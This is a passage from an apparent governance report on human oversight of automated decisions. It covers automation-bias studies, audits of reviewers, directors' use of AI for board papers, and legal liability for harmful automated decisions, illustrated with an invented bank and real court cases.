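Drozd made one finding on evidence, in Cigna's favour, that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again. A fourth plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

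Later that month, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027, so the figure of 1.2 seconds remains an allegation. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

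A company can reasonably argue for letting software reject a claim when the treatment plainly does not match the diagnosis, since a doctor may have little to add. But the company should disclose that software makes the decision, and it cannot use software this way where a contract or statute requires a doctor's review.

### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people who have time to check a machine often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced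 radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment did not measure how radiologists treat a product they have used for years.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Some of the gap may reflect the help the comparison group got from correct AI advice, so the trial does not show that doctors would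 have done better with no AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the harder questions may also have had more convincing sources. Still, a bank should be wary of a tool that attaches impressive documents to every recommendation.

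Other research is more reassuring. Of 13 studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weak evidence of bias or none. In a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the trial included no planted errors, so it could not show what doctors would do with a bad assessment.

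People can also rely on AI too little. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. Some professionals worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

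Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, but they took its advice only slightly more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the fair one. Choosing between strangers who added up numbers is very different from real hiring, but the result suggests that reviewers can lose much of a tool's accuracy and still adopt its bias.

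None of these experiments involved people who review money-laundering alerts, whose situation differs in an important way. About 96% of the invented bank's alerts are false alarms, so a reviewer who closes every alert without reading it is right 96% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation. The more likely mistake at the bank is therefore to ignore a correct alert. If the bank then adds an AI agent that recommends closing most alerts, automation bias will also push reviewers towards closing correct ones.

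### What improves a reviewer's judgment

*Trusting the Tool* also summarises research on reducing over-reliance. Requiring people to decide before they see the machine's answer helps. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A paragraph on why a payment looks innocent may therefore do harm, while a link to the invoice lets the reviewer check for herself.

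*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of warnings. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light rating the reliability of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error of about six points. Three other AI models set the traffic light, so it would not help with a mistake that all the models make, and a green light might even discourage doctors from checking.

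This research qualifies an influential criticism by the policy scholar Ben Green. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green concluded that the policies give false reassurance and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for bad algorithms. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that human oversight would work before relying on it.

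Later experiments support Green's demand for evidence better than the claim that people cannot review automated decisions effectively. In Chanda's experiment, doctors who were right at first resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time, so their review had some value but was not safe to rely on. How well people review seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether they have to answer for the result, so a company has to measure its own reviewers' performance rather than rely on published studies.

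### Auditing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and needs its own tests. A company can test it by measuring how often reviewers overrule the system, recording how long they spend on each decision, and checking whether they catch planted errors.

An overrule rate means little until the company knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a bank's loan system recommends 2,000 refusals a month and reviewers reverse ten. That may be fine if the system is almost always right. To find out, the bank could ask experienced lenders to judge 200 of those applications without seeing the recommendation. If they would have approved ten of the 200, the system is probably wrong about 100 times a month, and almost certainly at least 40, so the reviewers are missing at least three-quarters of its mistakes. The bank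 should also check whether the ten reversals were right and whom they helped, because the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

Reviewers can average 4.6 minutes per alert even if they close half their alerts in 12 seconds, provided they spend nine minutes on each of the rest. Auditors should therefore look at the full distribution of review times, and at the computer's record of which documents each reviewer opened. A reviewer who closed an alert without opening the customer's file did not review it, however long it was on her screen.

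Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff watch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how to separate that bias from ordinary mistakes by counting how often wrong output makes someone abandon a correct judgment. This requires asking for the reviewer's opinion before and after she sees the output.

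A bank can get a similar measure without interrupting anyone. It prepares 100 cases in which the tool's recommendation is wrong, and gives each case to one reviewer with the recommendation and to another without it. If reviewers get 90 right without the recommendation and 60 with it, the recommendation lowers their accuracy on these cases by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If they get only 60 right either way, they need better training or information, and hiding the recommendation won't help.

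The bank should spread the planted cases thinly through normal work, because reviewers who expect a test will read more carefully than usual. It should track them, as it does seeded cases, and repeat the exercise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions when they first received a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits.

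### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the system and of the company that built it.

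The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a possible example. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* says that the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

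An investigator with 4.6 minutes per alert could end up in a similar position. If she closes the alert about the furniture shop and the money turns out to be criminal, the file will show her name and her reason, but not who decided to employ ten reviewers instead of 65.

One reply is that better job design can prevent this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as an organisational problem first and an interface design problem second. It sets out two conditions for real human control: the system must respond to the person's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. The bank could partly meet the second condition by letting reviewers mark an alert "not enough time to review" and send it to the manager who sets staffing. If the manager closes the alert anyway, the record will show who made that choice.

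This reply is convincing for the bank, where reviewers handle a steady flow of cases and more staff would help. It is less convincing for jobs like the one in Uber's car, where someone has to stay alert for hours in case of a rare failure. Few people can do that well, however the job is defined. A company that benefits from having someone to blame also has little reason to redesign the job, unless a regulator or its own board asks to see the audit results.

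### When to remove the reviewer

The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argues that companies should not rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. A reviewer can do harm by overruling a tool that is usually right. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases, and its reviewers correct 40% of its mistakes but also overturn 3% of its correct answers. In every 100 cases, they fix 2 and spoil an average of 2.85, so overall accuracy falls to about 94%.

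If a tool is right in a share *p* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its mistakes but make a share *d* of its correct answers wrong, they improve accuracy only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *dp*. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *d*. For one that is right 80% of the time, it must be more than 4 times *d*. Reviewers therefore find it harder to improve accuracy as the tool gets better. But this calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, and a company may reasonably keep reviewers who introduce three trivial mistakes for every serious one they prevent.

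Removing the reviewer makes most sense when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, the company later learns which decisions were wrong, and the law allows it. Small increases in overdraft limits are a good example. The bank finds out within months who failed to repay, and it can spend the reviewers' salaries on more frequent tests. People would still supervise the system by watching its results and intervening when something looks wrong. They would also hear appeals. A human is often more useful there than in routine approval because the customer brings information that the tool never had. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the company has to offer a human appeal anyway.

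The same approach works badly for the 18,000 low-scoring money-laundering alerts. Closing them automatically would amount to raising the alert threshold to suit the number of staff, which the FFIEC warns against. Nobody would appeal the wrongly closed alerts, because launderers benefit from being overlooked. If one in 200 of these alerts is real, the bank would miss 90 true cases a month. It could use the 300 hours it saved to investigate a random sample of 600 alerts properly, but it would find only about three of the 90. The sample would at least let the directors estimate how many cases the bank misses for lack of reviewers, which they could weigh against the cost of hiring more.

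## Directors' own use of AI for board papers and advice

A director who reads an AI summary of the board papers is in much the same position as a bank investigator who reads an AI agent's recommendation to close an alert. Either can accept the AI's output or check it against the source, which takes longer. The bank can audit its investigators, but a director usually reads at home, and the company may not know that she used AI.

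### What directors use it for

Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a June 2026 survey that the magazine ran with the Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards. OnBoard, which published the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), also sells board software. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey that the accounting firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance, mainly of company secretaries and in-house lawyers rather than directors.

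| | Corporate Board Member | OnBoard | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 104 directors of US public companies | 531 people who sit on boards or work for them | Staff of 92 public and 14 private companies |
| Use of AI for board work in the past six months | 82% of directors | 92% of directors | 71% of public companies did not know |
| Use of AI to summarise papers | About 30% of directors | 54% of directors who used AI | |
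| Policies | 54% had no guidance; 6% had a formal policy for the board | 38% of boards had no policy; 6% enforced one | 51% of public companies had no policy or guidance for the board |

The first two surveys' findings on summaries differ by more than chance would explain, and both sponsors benefit if boards worry about the software they use. Deloitte's figures are more troubling. Most of the people who run board meetings could not say whether their directors used AI, and only 8% of public companies expected anyone to review AI output or check its sources. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using public AI tools, yet 96% knew of no case in which board papers had gone into an unapproved tool. Directors may use the public tools only for general questions, or they may not ask what their colleagues upload.

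Some directors use AI to challenge their thinking. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a chief executive who has it play an activist investor, and a director who asks it to argue against every acquisition. Other executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. These uses seem safer than summaries, because a director can judge an argument by reading it but cannot see what a summary has left out.

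### Justice Lee's remarks in *Bekier*

In *Bekier*, the Star Entertainment case, Justice Lee also wrote several paragraphs about AI. The decision did not depend on them, so later judges may find them persuasive but are not bound by them. The events at Star took place before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody claimed the directors had used anything like it.

Lee started from the size of modern board packs, which he said had grown from a "modest bundle of papers" into "an electronic publishing project" (quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting*). He accepted that AI could help directors cope. At paragraph 391, which Bell quotes, he wrote that it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. At paragraph 394, he wrote that any use should be "controlled and transparent" and that boards should adopt formal policies "rather than just wink at informal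 'shadow' use". In his view, ethical reasoning and judgment rest "with directors, not machines". According to Shadow AI Watch, a website on unapproved AI use, Lee restated these views at paragraph 1956, in a passage on information overload.

Lee called a policy prudent but did not say that a director who privately consults a chatbot breaches the duty of care. However, Chief Justice Bell has endorsed the passage on transparency and formal policies, so an Australian director who hides such use is unlikely to receive much sympathy.

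Lee also repeated the point from *Healey*, which directors often overlook, that a board can control the information it receives. If a pack is too long to read, the board can send it back. NACD, the American directors' association, similarly argued in 2024 that summarising bloated papers doesn't fix the poor report writing behind them. It added that directors can only tell whether a summary is good by reading the whole report, which defeats the purpose of the summary.

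### Two cases of following ChatGPT

Lanmar was an Australian defence consultancy with about 40 employees. Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor each controlled a third of its shares, and all three were directors. In early 2025, while the company was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor decided that Landes contributed too little and asked ChatGPT what to do about him.

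*When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, describes the resulting document, "HR problem resolution". It treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director who controlled a third of the company. It suggested moving business to companies that did not include him, which might have breached the other two directors' duties. Its last step was to make him a more passive shareholder. Over the following months, the other two shut Landes out of the naval bid, hired staff without him, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and held meetings without his knowledge. They also stopped paying the dividends the three had agreed to expect.

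Landes's company sued, and on 10 July 2026 Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, also reported as *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*. Black found oppression, which in Australian company law means commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder. He rejected both sides' valuations, so he could not order the pair to buy Landes's shares. He instead appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in the company, including those Drebber and O'Connor controlled.

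Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* quotes Black's view that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law. He added that the pair's research "did not extend to taking legal advice". Black also suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft a board resolution, partly because the resolution used "he or she" when all the directors were men.

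Using ChatGPT was not itself wrongful, and the court would presumably have reached the same result if the pair had followed a friend's bad advice. Black accepted that they may genuinely have believed Landes was underperforming, and excluding him might have been lawful if they had also made a reasonable offer for his shares. A company lawyer would probably have told them this at the outset.

Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought a studio and agreed to pay another $250 million if the studio's games earned enough. According to Bell's account of *Fortis Advisors v Krafton* (2026), the company's lawyers warned its chief executive that dismissing the studio's key employees would not end this obligation and might lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive turned to ChatGPT, followed nearly all its recommendations and later deleted the chats. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that Krafton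 had breached the agreement by dismissing those employees without valid cause and taking control of the studio. The chats became evidence at the trial because they lacked the legal privilege that protects a client's communications with a lawyer.

In both cases, people asked a chatbot how to do something they already wanted to do. Bell warns that these tools tend to agree with their users. A director who wants to test a proposal should ask the chatbot for the strongest case against it and for the facts a lawyer would need. She can then take the answers to a lawyer.

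### The paragraph on page 412

Suppose the invented bank's board meets in December 2026. The vendor has missed its November deadline for repairing the payment monitor, so the bank still depends on investigators to check risky instant payments by hand. The board pack is 600 pages long. A paragraph in an appendix, on page 412, says that investigators have checked only 38% of these payments since 16 November because of staff absences, and have let the rest through. The chief executive's report, on page 9, says that "manual checks remain in place".

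Anna asks the bank's AI service for a two-page summary. The summary repeats the sentence from page 9 but leaves out the paragraph on page 412.

Nothing in the summary is false. If Anna checks each sentence against the pack, she will find the one about manual checks on page 9 and be satisfied. This check catches statements the tool has made up, but to catch an omission she has to start from the pack itself or from something she already knows.

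Board papers can mislead directors even when no AI was used to write them. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, Star's board packs sometimes buried relevant facts in appendices, and the chief executive's reports sometimes understated them.

The company secretary, who organises the board's meetings and papers, has the best chance of catching the problem. Before sending out the pack, she should ask the author of each paper for a half-page list of every failed control, breached limit and late action, with page numbers. Tom Reid, the head of payment operations, would then have to list the paragraph on page 412 or answer for leaving it out. She should also put a current figure beside each promise in the October report. The phrase "remain in place" gives no figure, so she would ask Reid what share of the payments his staff had checked.

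She can also test the summary tool on old packs. If she marks 50 paragraphs that the board turned out to need and the tool's summaries include 45 of them, its recall is 90%, give or take about eight percentage points, so it would leave out about one important paragraph in ten.

Anna can use the summary to decide what to read first, but not what to skip. She should also ask the tool a narrower question, such as where the pack describes an unfinished check, an overdue test or a missed target. That question is more likely than a request for a summary to turn up page 412, but the tool could still miss it.

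Ben chairs the risk committee, so he should read all the money-laundering papers closely, including the appendices, and phone Reid before the meeting. Carla has no special role, but she remembers what management promised in October. She can compare page 9 with that, notice that the page doesn't give the number of payments staff checked, and ask for it.

At two minutes a page, reading the whole 600-page pack takes 20 hours. If each of nine directors read only 50 pages, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them read page 412 would be 1 − (11/12)^9, or about 54%. If each director read a different 67 pages, one of them would be certain to read it. But dividing up the pack would not excuse directors from reading the rest, and the board would do better to demand a pack of 150 pages.

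If nine directors each read an AI summary of a board paper, the board has less protection against missing something than it seems to. Directors who use the same tool and ask it for the same thing will tend to miss the same paragraph. Management may also have used that tool to write part of the paper.

This board has known since October that the monitor is failing, so unlike Star's non-executive directors, it could hardly say that nothing had aroused its suspicion.

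### What a board policy should contain

A policy for the invented bank might look like this:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approved tools | Directors use only the bank's own AI service for board work that involves confidential information. The bank gives each of them an account and training. |
| Confidentiality | Nobody puts board papers into a personal account. Legal advice and notes of private sessions stay out of every AI tool unless the general counsel agrees. |
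| Disclosure by management | Each paper says on its first page whether AI produced any of its analysis, summaries or recommendations, how staff obtained and checked that material, and whether management considers it reliable. |
| Disclosure by directors | A director who uses AI analysis in a board discussion says so and gives the company secretary a copy. |
| Checks against the source | Whoever relies on AI output checks its facts and figures against the original, then looks in the original for anything important it omits. |
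| Recording | No AI note-taker joins a meeting unless the chair has agreed and told everyone present. |
| Minutes | The minutes record any AI analysis separately from the directors' reasons. |

Thompson Coburn's *Directors’ Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) recommends similar limits on tools and confidential papers. OnBoard warns that consumer chatbots train on users' uploads by default, so a director who pastes in a takeover plan may be disclosing it. But a ban alone would probably fail because, as Bell points out, frustrated directors who have no secure tool may use an insecure one in secret. In Deloitte's survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support the use of AI in board work, which gives their directors a reason to use insecure tools secretly.

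The rule on management's disclosure is the one Bell suggests. On page 9 of the December pack, the statement might read: "AI drafted this report from departmental papers. My office checked every figure in it but did not check for omissions. I consider the figures reliable." Carla would then know to look for omissions. The rule should exempt the use of AI to correct spelling, because directors would soon ignore a notice that appeared on every page.

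Disclosure by directors is harder to require, because it may discourage them from testing half-formed ideas. Skadden's *Do's and Don'ts of Using AI* (2025) warns that regulators and opponents in lawsuits may be able to obtain a director's AI chats, and Bell expects lawyers to use them in cross-examination. Those chats would still exist under a rule against disclosure. Requiring directors to disclose only what they bring into the boardroom seems a fair compromise, as long as they also use the approved tool for private preparation.

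AI note-takers can cause problems for a board that hasn't decided to use them. Robins Kaplan's *Board Governance in the Age of AI* describes a committee chair who noticed an absent member's AI assistant joining an online meeting. The assistant automatically joined every meeting in the member's calendar and sent notes to everyone on the invitation. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) discusses a Delaware ruling of 28 August 2026 on the risks when AI transcripts of board meetings differ from the official minutes.

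Minutes need only the main points of discussion and the broad reasons for a decision. Bell worries that directors will speak less frankly if a machine keeps every word. The vendor Govenda offers to delete the transcript once the minutes are finished. A company may delete transcripts on a regular schedule, but it must stop deleting records when it expects a lawsuit.

A good minute shows what the tool contributed and why the directors decided as they did. For example:

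*The board considered pages 398 to 415. Management had used the bank's AI service to forecast when staff would clear the backlog of unchecked payments. The forecast was 20 January. Mr Reid had checked the data but not the assumption that nobody would be on leave. The directors did not rely on the forecast. They resolved to stop opening accounts online from 14 December, because 62% of the risky payments were going through unchecked and new accounts carried the greatest risk. Carla asked for a weekly count of checked payments.*

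If the minutes said only that the board "considered the AI analysis and approved the recommendation", a court could not tell whether any director had their own reason for approving it.

A policy tells directors which AI tool they may use and what they must check. That is a better reason to have one than OnBoard's suggestion that policies improve boards. Among OnBoard's respondents whose boards enforced a policy, 88% said the board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55% of those whose boards had no policy. But only 32 respondents were on boards that enforced one, they were rating their own boards, and OnBoard acknowledges that such boards tend to be larger and better resourced.

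### Could AI replace the board?

The law professor Martin Petrin, whom Bell quotes, expects AI to end the corporate board. In Petrin's "fused boards", a single program would replace all the human directors and do their work better. Eventually the division between board and management would disappear too, because one AI system would run the whole company.

Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche use the term "tech nirvana fallacy" for comparing real, imperfect directors with perfect technology that does not exist. AI has improved so much since they wrote in 2020 that doubts about its ability are now weaker. It would also be unfair to compare today's AI with an ideal board, since 87% of respondents to OnBoard's survey said that their board had at least one ineffective member.

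A better objection to Petrin is that someone has to decide whether the program should maximise returns to shareholders or also protect customers and employees, and how much legal risk it may take. The people who set those goals and can change them would be doing the most important part of a board's work. The law would have good reason to give them directors' duties, and if it did, the company would in effect have a board again.

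The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether Petrin is right. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board and a vote. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knows of other boards that have given a bot a vote but calls this "very uncommon". Lloyds Banking Group's AI agent, announced in April 2026, mainly helps executives and directors prepare for meetings. Diligent sells an "AI Board Member" that analyses papers and tracks actions but has no legal seat on the board.

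SKAI voted on every item, but that does not show that it voted well. A company could learn more by asking an AI system for its decision and reasons before each meeting, sealing the answer, and comparing it years later with the board's decision and the outcome. Ten large decisions a year would give only 30 comparisons in three years, which might be enough to identify a very poor tool but not one slightly better than the directors.

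Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence built the Lloyds system, opposes giving AI a formal vote but imagines that it could interrupt a meeting with an objection. Bell fears that such interruptions would stifle or steer the debate, because people defer to a machine that sounds confident. The interruptions could also stop a board from agreeing too quickly. Their effect probably depends largely on who speaks first. If the chair asks each director for a view before anyone sees the AI's answer, the directors will have to defend their own reasons or explain why they changed their minds.

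## Who is liable when an automated decision breaks the law or does harm

Someone harmed by a program's mistake has to find a person or company to sue, because a program has no money and no legal existence of its own.

Suppose the invented bank also uses a vendor's tool to compare customers' names with sanctions lists. In January 2027 the vendor installs an update that makes the tool treat similar names as identical but ignore some aliases. Over the next six weeks the tool freezes the accounts of 1,400 innocent customers, most of whom have Arabic names. It also misses four people who are on a list, and they move $2.3 million through the bank.

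One of the innocent customers is Samir, a baker. He asks the bank's chatbot when he can use his money, and it answers that freezes end within 24 hours, so he doesn't borrow from his brother to pay the rent on a second shop. The freeze lasts three weeks, and he loses the lease and $18,000 he had spent fitting out the shop.

### The bank

Samir has a contract with the bank, but it probably allows the bank to freeze an account it suspects. US sanctions law also protects anyone who relies on it in good faith. Good faith usually means honesty, so the law may protect a bank that carelessly froze the wrong account. Section 44 of Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 is stricter, because the bank must have reasonably believed it was complying with sanctions rules. A bank that never tested the update would find that harder to show.

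Neither protection obviously covers the chatbot's promise. Samir could cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he reasonably relied on the information, and that he lost money as a result. He did, and the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

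Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

The famous *Moffatt* decision carries little weight as a precedent. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal that decided it to a small claims court. According to Sookman, the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. Courts had also long treated a computer as its owner's tool. In 1972, for example, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

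Sookman also points out that Air Canada did little to defend itself. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it apparently did not rely on any disclaimer. It might have argued that the chatbot's answer was wrong but not negligent, because the airline had tested the chatbot carefully. Samir's bank could make that argument only if it has test records to produce.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section, added by the bill AB 316, removes one defence and creates no new claim. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls it narrow but targeted, which is more accurate than the "simple but powerful guardrail" described in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help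 ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Samir would still have to prove everything that Moffatt proved, and the bank could still argue that it could not have foreseen his loss, that something else caused it, or that another person or entity, such as the vendor, was partly at fault.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. This weakens the argument about foresight, because freezing the wrong accounts is an obvious risk of any sanctions filter, even if nobody could have predicted that this one would freeze Samir's. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may see unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 is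 testing how much care AI developers must take. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The bank has fewer defences over the four people it missed. US civil penalties for breaching sanctions do not depend on fault, so OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, need only prove that the bank handled the payments. The maximum penalty for each payment is twice its value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, so the bank's total maximum would be at least $4.6 million. A good compliance programme does not excuse the breach, but it can reduce the penalty, and OFAC generally halves its starting figure for a bank that reports its own breach. In June 2022, Britain also stopped requiring proof of knowledge or suspicion for civil penalties for breaching sanctions.

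Together, these rules give an American bank a reason to freeze too many accounts. It is liable for every sanctioned person it misses, even if it was careful, but may owe nothing to an innocent customer whose account it freezes in good faith.

### The vendor

To recover its losses from the vendor, the bank would have to prove that the vendor broke their contract, for example by installing an update without testing it. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. If the bank pays $400,000 a year for the tool and loses $6 million, it may have to bear $5.6 million itself. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to review the terms on bias testing, audits and indemnities (promises to cover the customer's losses) in their contracts with AI vendors. A bank should do this before it signs, while it still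 has some bargaining power.

The cap does not bind Samir, because he never agreed to it. But American and English courts rarely hold a company liable in negligence for purely financial losses to someone it never dealt with, so he would probably have to base his claim on a statute.

Discrimination law might make software vendors liable for automated decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software screens out people who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). But US employment law applies to employers' agents as well as to employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according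 to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed, because under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity.

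No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim of age discrimination, and in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Workday also opposed wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants.

Samir could not use employment law, so he would need a discrimination statute that covers bank accounts. If that statute also applied to agents, Lin's reasoning would help him more if the tool froze accounts by itself than if it only sent names to investigators who made the decision. A vendor therefore has some reason to sell its product as a source of recommendations, even if it knows that its customers' staff have no time to check them.

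In another *Workday* ruling, in May 2026, a magistrate judge let the company withhold the data from its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues recommend that other companies arrange their tests in the same way. This may encourage vendors to look for bias, since they need not hand the results to people who sue them. But a bank that asks such a vendor about bias may learn only that it runs tests, and the vendor can hardly use secret tests to prove that its product is fair.

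American courts have dealt with a sanctions filter much like the one that flagged Samir. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a report from TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, listed his name as a match for names on OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Federal law requires such agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports accurate, and a jury awarded 8,185 people more than $60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could claim damages over the inaccurate reports. The others had suffered no concrete harm because TransUnion had not sent their reports to any business during the period in question. Samir certainly suffered concrete harm, but the federal law covers companies that supply reports about consumers and may not apply to a vendor whose software runs inside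 a bank.

If Samir lived in Germany, he could look to the EU's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to produce, or if a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

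The vendor can rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But it cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later update it controlled, and no contract can limit its liability to the victim. A bank that built the tool for its own use, or put its own name on it, would count as the manufacturer.

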